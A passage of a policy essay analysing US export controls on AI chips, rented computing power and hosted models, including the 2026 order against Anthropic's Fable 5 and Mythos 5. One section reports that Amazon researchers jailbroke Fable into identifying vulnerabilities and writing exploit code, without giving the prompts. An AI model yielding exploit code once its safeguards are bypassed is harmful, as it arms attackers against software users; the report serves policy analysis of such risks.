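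Either method could work for missing safeguards if a law made them a recipient condition. A regulator could publish a red flag for customers that resell a powerful model through anonymous accounts, and the cloud company would then have to ask the start-up about its screening. Or the regulator could send the cloud company a letter naming the start-up. The red flag would cover far more sales, but the letter would leave less room to dispute what the cloud company knew.

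### Knowing about some customers and knowing about this one

A cloud company with fifty business customers may know from experience that about one in ten has no real safeguards. If the fifty are a random sample, the company can be 99.5 percent sure that at least one of them is unfit. But the chance that any particular customer is unfit is only 10 percent, which is not a high probability. Lawyers distinguish general knowledge that some customers are unfit from specific knowledge that a particular customer is.

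The US Supreme Court has dealt with this difference in three recent cases. All three concern secondary liability, meaning responsibility for helping someone else do wrong. They show how reluctant American judges are to hold a supplier responsible for what some of its customers do, though they are not about export law, where the forbidden act is the supply itself.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the Islamic State group was using their services and did too little to stop it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and their services were not tied closely enough to the attack. The Court said the result might differ if a supplier sold a terrorist group goods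 so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. That exception could matter for an AI model that gives real help in making weapons, though the supplier would still have to know a good deal about the buyer.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the start-up's case because it involved middlemen. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers for supplying dealers who sold to cartel traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided and abetted illegal sales. The Court accepted that some dealers break the law and that the manufacturers know it. But it ruled unanimously against Mexico, which had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. A cloud company whose customers resell its model could make much the same argument about the resellers' buyers.

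In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the supplier's knowledge was much more specific. Over about two years, a monitoring company working for Sony sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices, each identifying an internet address that someone had allegedly used to infringe copyright, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury had awarded a billion dollars. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment on March 25, 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, and the other two agreed with the result but not his reasoning, according to Crouch's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026).

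The Court held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that this intent can be proved only if the provider induced the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement". Internet access has many lawful uses and Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, so even specific knowledge of infringement did not make Cox liable. Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* notes that continuing to serve "known infringers" does not by itself make a provider liable.

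A general-purpose AI model also has many lawful uses, so a court that applied this reasoning to AI would rarely hold a supplier liable for a customer's wrongdoing. But there are reasons not to apply it. Copyright law has no statutory framework for this kind of liability, as Crouch points out, and the Court relied on its own earlier decisions. A legislature can make knowledge enough by statute, as Congress did when it banned transferring dangerous germs to an unregistered person. A negligent entrustment claim also differs, because it concerns the supplier's own carelessness and requires no intention to help.

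BIS's rules mostly require specific knowledge, since an exporter must know something about where this item is going or what this buyer will do with it. But published presumptions make the line between specific and general knowledge less clear. In its guidance on Chinese chips, BIS concludes that companies probably made such chips in breach of the rules, and applies that conclusion to every chip of that kind. In a secondary liability case, a supplier that knew only the general pattern might have defended itself by saying that it knew nothing about the transaction in dispute. Under the guidance, a supplier that knows the general pattern has to ask.

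### Why a supplier may prefer not to know

A rule that penalizes only knowing sales can discourage suppliers from checking their buyers. Suppose a supplier earns 10 on each sale, one buyer in ten is unfit, and checking a buyer costs 1. A knowing sale to an unfit buyer costs 200 in penalties, so a supplier that finds an unfit buyer turns it away. Checking every buyer therefore lowers the supplier's average profit per buyer from 10 to 8.

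If only actual knowledge counts, a supplier that never checks its buyers earns 10 on each one and never pays a penalty. A supplier that checks ten buyers and sells to nine earns 90 and spends 10 on the checks, which leaves 80, or 8 per buyer. Checking therefore reduces the supplier's earnings by a fifth and brings no legal benefit.

Now suppose that reason to know is enough, and let *q* be the chance that the authorities catch an unfit sale. One buyer in ten is unfit, so a supplier that doesn't check faces an expected penalty of 0.1 × 200 × *q*, or 20*q*, and earns 10 − 20*q*. A supplier that checks still earns 8, so checking is more profitable once *q* is above 10 percent. The same threshold follows from the cost of finding one unfit buyer, which is 10 for ten checks plus 10 for the lost sale. The supplier will accept that cost of 20 only if it is less than the expected penalty for an unfit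 sale, 200*q*.

If *q* also applies to knowing sales, the expected penalty for an unfit sale is between 10 and 20 when *q* is between 5 and 10 percent. A supplier that already knew a buyer was unfit would refuse the sale, because the expected penalty exceeds the profit of 10. But checking whether buyers are unfit would still cost the supplier more than it saved. Below 5 percent, the supplier would profit even from selling to a buyer it knew was unfit.

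The calculation assumes that the supplier cares only about money, that it treats a risk of a 200 fine as equal to a certain loss of the same expected size, and that the check never makes a mistake. It also assumes that every unfit buyer shows some warning sign, since without one the supplier would not have reason to know. The result depends heavily on the assumptions about buyers and checks.

| Share of buyers who are unfit | Share of unfit buyers the check finds | Detection rate above which checking pays |
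|---|---|---|
| One in ten | All | 10% |
| One in a hundred | All | 55% |
| One in ten | Half | 7.5% |
| One in ten | None | 5% |

If one buyer in a hundred is unfit, a supplier has to run a hundred checks to find that buyer. At one in two hundred, the checks would cost more than the penalty, so the supplier would lose money by checking even if the authorities caught every unfit sale. To give suppliers a financial reason to check for rare but very dangerous buyers, the penalty would have to be much larger or the checks much cheaper.

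The two rows for imperfect checks apply only if a court accepts the check as proof that the supplier had no reason to know. If it does, suppliers have more reason to adopt a bad check than a good one, because they lose no sales from a check that flags no buyers. A law that rewards checking therefore has to address the quality of the checks, or many suppliers may just collect forms that nobody reads.

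David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) distinguishes two kinds of people who arrange not to know, foxes and ostriches. A fox avoids the facts so that it can do what it already planned and deny responsibility later. An ostrich avoids them because they would be unwelcome, and some ostriches would have behaved properly if forced to look. A cloud company that designs its form to avoid learning which start-ups are careless, so that it can sell to them, is a fox. A salesman who dreads an awkward conversation with his best customer is more of an ostrich. Luban thinks the fox is at least as blameworthy as someone who acts with full knowledge, but that the ostrich may be less so.

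Alexander Sarch, in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), also doubts that willful ignorance is always as bad as knowledge. He thinks how bad it is depends on how seriously the person failed in a duty to find out. The EAR guidance imposes a duty to inquire only after a red flag, so a cloud company that sees no red flag and asks no questions has breached no duty under that guidance, even if it hoped not to find out.

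## How do the rules work for chips and rented computing power?

A company that sells advanced AI chips can no longer protect itself by asking its buyers few questions. BIS began to remove that protection with guidance in May 2025 and went much further with a rule in November 2026. Between the two, it relaxed its policy on some chips for China, subject to conditions that include the recipient's own security.

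All of these controls have to deal with developers training models on rented chips. BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restriction to chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then moved up the list of importers of American AI chips, as data centers there rented computing power to Chinese customers. The Chinese internet company Tencent has an agreement with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

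Most of the controls depend on whether a restricted-country company is involved. That means a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

### May 2025: guidance for chip sellers

On May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on companies that rent out computing power. Under the statement, exports of advanced chips to such companies, transfers of chips already abroad, and support from Americans anywhere in the world could each require a license if they would help train AI models for a restricted-country company.

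But the license requirement applied only to someone who also knew that the finished model would serve military intelligence or a program for weapons of mass destruction. A seller who knew that a Malaysian data center was training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer needed no license under the statement. Sellers rarely know what a model will do before it is trained, so this condition probably excused most sales. The statement also covered only training, not a Chinese company's renting of chips to run a finished model for its users.

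BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, lists eleven new red flags for sellers. Most help a seller recognize a buyer that may secretly pass the chips on, such as one that received no advanced chips before October 2022 or wants a large delivery sent to a home address. Another red flag is a buyer that rents out computing power and does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China. BIS also advised sellers to investigate a new customer's owners, collect signed statements about end use, and visit data centers or rely on independent auditors. It recommended extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough electricity for several thousand chips.

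BIS wanted sellers to ask whether a data center had enough power and cooling for the servers it had ordered. This mainly checks whether the buyer is honest about where the servers will go, because a buyer whose site cannot run them may be planning to send them elsewhere. BIS's guidance did not tell sellers to ask how well the buyer would protect its chips from misuse or its customers' models from theft.

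### January 2026: security conditions for chips sent to China

Exporters could already apply for a license to send advanced chips to China, but officials reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 are too powerful to qualify.

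The exporter must certify a long list of facts to get this review. Some conditions protect American buyers. For example, the total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received from the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims.

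The exporter must also confirm that no military or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them. It must submit descriptions of the recipient's customer checks and physical security, and a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient won't pass on model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

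These are safeguards conditions, but BIS set no minimum standard for them. In its summary of the rule, BIS refers to a recipient that has "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the operative paragraph only requires the applicant to "describe the physical security". Similarly, BIS's introduction says customer checks must be "rigorous", but the paragraph on certification only requires a description of them. Officials can refuse an application that describes weak security, so the condition has some force, but an exporter can't tell in advance what would be enough. Physical security also doesn't stop a thief from copying model weights over the internet.

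The customer checks are also meant only to keep out military users, weapons programs and parties on BIS's lists. A recipient could meet that condition and still rent computing power to a lawful but careless customer whose model is later stolen by criminals.

Whether good security helps an export application still depends on where the chips are going. If an exporter wants to send H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Shanghai, officials will consider the site's security and customer checks, but if the same company wants the chips for a site in Malaysia, the presumption of denial remains, however secure the site is.

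### November 2026: a license for supplying the supplier

BIS released its rule on rented computing power, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on November 15, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual credit as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

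The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are going to a foreign data center that gives restricted-country companies more than a set amount of computing power. The section covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory. BIS decides on applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply. Unlike the May 2025 statement, the section does not require the supplier to know of any military purpose, so civilian uses, such as a Chinese retailer's shopping assistant, count in the same way as military ones.

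The section doesn't cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them, as National Law Review points out. Under the section, a Chinese company could rent any number of chips in Texas. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill on American cloud providers in June 2026, but it would only let the providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

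**The threshold.** BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs. A data center exceeds the threshold when it gives restricted-country companies access to an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000.

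The threshold equals 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, by National Law Review's count. That is less than half of what one customer could have bought in a year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded. Tencent's 100,000 leased chips would be about 130 times the threshold even if they were all H100s.

TPP measures speed, and the threshold is the same however long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year therefore stays below it, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, even though the first company does about 45 times as much computation. For training, total computation usually matters more than speed. BIS presumably chose speed because a seller can count chips at the time of sale but cannot know how long a customer will use them.

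BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers, because an operator could otherwise try to stay under the threshold by spreading its customers over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network connection, which can be purely digital, lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

Suppose an American company's data center in Johor, Malaysia, rents 600 H100s to restricted-country companies. That comes to 600 × 15,832, or 9,499,200, which is under the threshold. The company's second site, in Batam, Indonesia, rents them another 200, which adds 3,166,400. If the two sites balance their workloads over a shared network, their combined total of 12,665,600 puts both over the threshold. A seller who knows this needs a license to send covered chips to either site, even though the operator is headquartered in the United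 States. The American headquarters does exempt sales to the two sites from a separate license requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, provided the seller reports them to BIS. The license requirement for sites over the threshold applies to anything in the covered categories that is "destined to" them, so even one replacement chip for a Japanese bank's servers there would seem to count.

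The operator could get back under the threshold by taking 43 chips away from its restricted-country customers, or by running the two sites separately. Ten unlinked sites could each rent out 700 H100s and all stay under it. A customer would find it hard to train one large model on chips spread across unlinked sites, which is a good reason to count linked sites together. The customer could still run a finished model for its users on those chips, since each site can answer requests without the others.

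The section covers computing power supplied "to or for" restricted-country companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes renting to an unrestricted customer that trains models for such a company or provides models to it. Renting 800 H100s to a Singaporean start-up that is building a model for a client in Shenzhen would therefore be covered. The part about providing models could apply to many rentals, because many AI developers with no Chinese owners have some Chinese customers.

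An operator can need a license to change how its chips are used after delivery, even if it had no part in importing them. Suppose the Johor and Batam sites rented only 700 H100s to restricted-country companies when the last chips arrived, and the operator later decides to increase that to 800. No chip moves, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which requires a license.

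According to National Law Review, anyone who supplies the chips without a license must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require BIS authorization and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The notice informs honest operators and also gives BIS evidence, because receiving it makes it hard for an operator to claim it had never heard of the rule.

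Data centers that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" here, though it appears to mean the 12,000,000 threshold.

Chips that run "exclusively" for a commercial recommender system need no license if the seller files an online report, according to Holland & Knight. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as a video app does when it picks the next clip. BIS excluded anything that generates new content. Because of the word "exclusively", a Chinese video company that ranks clips on rented chips would lose the exemption if it also used them to train a chatbot. The exemption is the only real test of purpose in this section, and it favors the customer.

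### How a data center's silence becomes the seller's knowledge

Note 3 to the section requires a seller to obtain enough information about a data center's own customer checks to show BIS. Otherwise, a seller could easily evade the section by not asking about the data center's customers. If the data center won't or can't provide the information, that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller first resolves the red flag.

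Suppose a server maker wants to sell the Johor site another 100 chips. It asks about the site's customers, and the operator shows it records of the 600 chips rented to restricted-country companies. Based on those figures, the server maker needs no license under section 744.24. But it has read in the site's brochure that Johor shares its workloads with Batam, so it asks about Batam too. The operator answers that Batam's customer list is confidential.

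The server maker still doesn't know that Batam rents out 200 chips to restricted-country companies, but BIS can now presume that it knows. To clear up the doubt, the server maker might persuade the operator to let an independent auditor see the list and confirm a total. Otherwise it can apply for a license or drop the sale.

A data center operator whose contracts or local privacy law prevent it from naming customers is still "unable" to provide the information, so its seller is in the same position as the seller to an operator that is hiding something. This is hard on honest operators, but a presumption that applied only to dishonest refusals would be nearly useless, because the seller usually can't tell whether a refusal is honest.

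Note 3 also requires more information than the threshold seems to need. The license requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the checks must show whether persons in restricted countries have any direct or indirect ownership or control of the customer. If a Chinese investor holds 3 percent of a Singaporean start-up, the start-up has no Chinese parent in the usual sense, but the data center's checks must still find the investor. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", National Law Review reports. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be extending the idea of an ultimate parent to cover control as well as ownership. Until BIS explains how the two tests relate, a nervous seller may count the start-up as Chinese.

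### Safeguards and ownership

BIS treats the customer screening in Note 3 mainly as a way to find out who owns the customers, so the note is less of a safeguards test than it appears.

| Provision | What makes the buyer unfit? |
|---|---|
| May 2025 policy statement | Forbidden purpose, combined with a restricted-country customer |
| January 2026 rule: physical security | Missing safeguards, with no stated minimum |
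| January 2026 rule: customer checks | Missing safeguards against forbidden users and purposes |
| January 2026 rule: limits on passing on model weights | Missing safeguards against undisclosed users |
| Section 744.24: 12,000,000 threshold | Customers' headquarters or parent companies |
| Section 744.24: Note 3 | Customer checks that do not reveal ownership or control |
| Section 744.23, as BIS reads it | Headquarters or parent company of the buyer or main user |

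A data center that doesn't screen its customers would fail under Note 3, but one that traces every owner would pass even if its servers were open to hackers. Weak security might let a restricted-country group take over the chips or steal another customer's model, which is close to the harm BIS wants to prevent, but section 744.24 doesn't require the seller to ask about security.

Under the January rule, BIS examines security only at sites in China and Macau, so it would review the security of a data center in Shanghai but not of one in Johor.

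### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

In the introduction to the November rule, BIS also interprets the older section 744.23, which requires a license for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS states that this requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the entity receives or operates the chips. Under its interpretation, a chip is also "for" a Chinese company that buys it through someone else, or that is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of the data center. Companies that broke the rule under that interpretation should report themselves to BIS.

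The 50 percent test and the new threshold apply to different data centers. In each of these cases, the site has only H100s and one Chinese company rents the stated number of them.

| Chips at the site | Chips the Chinese company rents | Aggregate TPP rented | Over the threshold in 744.24? | Over half the site, as in BIS's reading of 744.23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 949,920 | No | Yes |
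| 1,000 | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 158,320,000 | Yes | No |

The older section can therefore still matter for small data centers. The rules are less clear about a site where several Chinese companies together rent 60 percent but none rents more than half. BIS refers to "an entity" as the primary user, which suggests that it would look at each company separately.

BIS has a reasonable argument from the text. "For" is broader than "to", and a chip in Malaysia that one Chinese company uses all day is, in practice, there for that company. BIS can also point to its May 2025 industry guidance, which described the earlier expansion of the controls as a response to Chinese operations that were, among other things, "accessing datacenters with advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). A company that read this had some warning that BIS cared about remote use.

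Several law firms question BIS's new reading of the rules. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the older rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through other countries. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly say that "for an entity" included delivering computing power as a service, and treats the new reading as retroactive.

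The May 2025 policy statement is also awkward for BIS. In it, BIS told exporters that they might need a license to supply a data center training models for Chinese companies if they knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. If supplying a data center that worked mainly for a Chinese company already required a license whatever the use, BIS left out the most important fact for such an exporter. BIS could correctly answer that the statement dealt with other sections of its rules and also covered data centers where Chinese companies rented only a small share. But an exporter reading it in 2025 would reasonably have concluded that ordinary commercial renting was allowed.

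BIS's reading is therefore much easier to defend for future sales than for sales in 2024. The clause it interprets contains no percentage, so a company that rented 55 percent of its chips to a Chinese customer that year had no way to know that the limit was 50 percent. American courts generally expect a regulator to give fair notice of what a rule means before punishing anyone under it. The company must still decide whether to report itself, which would mean admitting to a violation that a court might later find it never committed.

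### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. A chip is an item, but using a chip in someone else's building looks like a service. BIS used to take this view, and it issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. WilmerHale quotes the agency's earlier advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology.

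BIS can revise its own advice, and it introduced the May 2025 statement as "an update to previous advisory opinions", but it cannot give itself a power that Congress withheld. Its recent conduct suggests some doubt that it had this power. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and WilmerHale infers that it did so because it thought it needed the power. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" under the existing rules do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not approved it when BIS issued its rule in November, as UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* reports.

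The inference is fair but not decisive. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits. A bill that stalls in the Senate in 2026 is also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

The strength of BIS's case probably depends on which part of the rule a court reviews. An American company that sells a chip to a data center in Johor is exporting an item, and BIS has long made exports depend on how the buyer will use the goods, as it does in the reactor rule. The part of section 744.24 that covers chip sales therefore seems fairly safe.

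The rule on later changes of use is more open to challenge, because the operator exports nothing. BIS can rely on its May 2025 description of an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user. Under that description, an operator that starts renting to Chinese companies has arguably made a transfer without moving anything.

The 90-day provision has the weakest support. An operator that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS may intend the provision mostly as a threat about future shipments. An operator that expects to need new chips every year or two will probably apply for the license even if a court would not have required it.

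Objectors can't easily attack the way BIS made the rule, either. BIS explained when it issued its January rule that the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual duty to consult the public first. The dispute may have to wait until BIS penalizes a company with enough at stake to fight.

### What sellers did next

Nvidia had started to limit how much computing power Chinese firms could rent before BIS published anything on the subject. According to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, Nvidia told cloud partners worldwide, in conversation rather than in writing, that at least 51 percent of their services under new deals must go to non-Chinese firms.

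After the rule took effect, some sellers went much further. They told companies that rent out AI computing power that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Stan cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed people. Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had also temporarily stopped its server makers from shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The November rule's separate license requirement covers all four countries, so the pause may have little to do with section 744.24.

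A limit of zero is far stricter than BIS's, which under section 744.24 lets a data center rent 757 H100s to companies from restricted countries before its supplier needs a license. But a seller that relies on this allowance has to add up chips across linked sites and keep the total current, and it risks a presumption of knowledge if a data center's records are inadequate. A seller that accepts no Chinese customers still has to check for them, but it can stop at the first one it finds. A Shanghai hospital that wants to rent ten chips in Singapore to read scans is far below any limit BIS set, but it may find no one willing to rent to it.

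The sellers have lost some business by refusing buyers. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally intended for data centers with Chinese customers, and that B300 rental prices fell about 7 percent in a month. Data centers in Asia are now looking for American customers instead. China has threatened countermeasures.

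## How do the rules work for hosted models and for model weights?

The US government has written detailed rules about who may buy or rent advanced chips, but it has no comparable rule about who may use an AI model over the internet. It first used export controls to restrict such use in June 2026, in a letter to Anthropic, and lifted the restriction 18 days later. BIS wrote a rule for model weights in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. AI companies therefore set most of the conditions that customers have to meet.

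### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

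Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the demand for a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models, including any "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

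Citing a copy of the letter, Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The letter did not explain why officials thought this likely. Anthropic learned only verbally about the jailbreak that had apparently prompted the letter.

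Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The other is section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

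The order restricted recipients by nationality, which did not match the danger that officials described. They feared use for a forbidden purpose and were alarmed by a weakness in Anthropic's own safeguards. No buyer could qualify by improving its security, because the order set no security requirement.

The government could defend this as a quick, crude measure, because intelligence services could easily have evaded a ban on known military users by working through front companies and ordinary accounts. But an intelligence service that can set up a front company can also use an American's account, and a nationality test doesn't stop that.

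### Objections to the order

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested the technique on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, keeping Fable from a foreign intelligence service did not deny that service the capability described in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position.

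Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set by statute and based on technical facts.

The government has a better argument than the Amazon report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It also thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Every Fable customer could then have something close to Mythos, which is a reason to look at who the customers are before a serious jailbreak appears. But this reason applies to careless or malicious Americans as much as to foreigners.

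The legal objections are stronger. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown says such grounds have never before been used for a license requirement covering every foreign person. The firm also doubts that a model counts as "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter didn't specify what. Even if a model is technology, BIS had long advised that remote use of software is not an export.

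Four members of the House of Representatives asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether Commerce had complied with the 2018 act, which requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike license decisions, do not need sign-off from other departments. His explanation answers the question fairly well for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but less well for the emerging-technology power, which has its own procedure.

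One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the order within about a week of the first reports of the suit, so the court may never decide whether access to a model can be an export.

### How the models came back

Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service can roughly guess where a user is, but a French engineer in Boston connects from the same place as her American colleagues. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship and nationality data. A similar order might therefore affect fewer Americans, but customers might have to provide their passport details to use a chatbot.

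Access to Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The exemption covered a list of named organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

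Lutnick's phrase probably refers to Anthropic's safeguards, though it sounds like a safeguards test for buyers. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in talks with the company and then turned to its commitments. A buyer's access depended on being on the list.

Officials let Mythos return four days before Fable, even though it has weaker built-in protections, because they knew who would be using it. A short list of known customers took the place of safeguards in the model. That was possible for 100 organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

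Fable's return depended on changes at Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable came back online the next day. Commerce reserved the right to reassess if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz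 is* (2026).

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to give governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale would make the next order less arbitrary, but it rates the supplier's defenses, so it would not help a supplier judge a buyer.

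### What has replaced the letter

No published rule has taken its place. In testimony in July, Kessler named President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, issued ten days before the letter, as the current framework. Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer doesn't take part. A developer that declines therefore breaks no rule, but it risks getting a letter like Anthropic's.

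The data center rule of November 2026 can indirectly affect hosted models because it also covers computing power used to supply models to restricted-country companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If an American developer serves the Shanghai hospital from a model running in Frankfurt, the chips it uses could count toward the data center's threshold. The rule does not apply if the developer serves the hospital from Texas.

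### What suppliers ask of their customers

Anthropic relies on monitoring how the general public uses the model. It keeps data from Fable customers for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and its classifiers block suspicious requests as they arrive. Customers don't have to prove anything about their security. The careless start-up from the opening case could presumably have signed up on launch day, and Anthropic would have noticed a problem only when someone began to misuse the chatbot.

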